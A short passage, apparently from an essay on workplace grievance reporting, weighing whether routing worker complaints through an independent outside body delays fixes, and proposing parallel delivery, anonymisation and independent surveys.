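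Employers may also argue that involving outsiders delays fixes. A supervisor who hears about a broken loading ramp in the morning can have it repaired by the afternoon, while an outside body might take a week to forward the complaint. But the worker's message could go to both at once, with the outside body keeping a copy that the company can't edit. If the worker wants to hide her name from her manager, the outside body would have to remove identifying details before forwarding the message, and that delay may be worth it for a complaint about the manager himself. The company could also ask workers its own daily questions, as Amazon does, to find problems to fix, while the board judges managers only by the independent survey.
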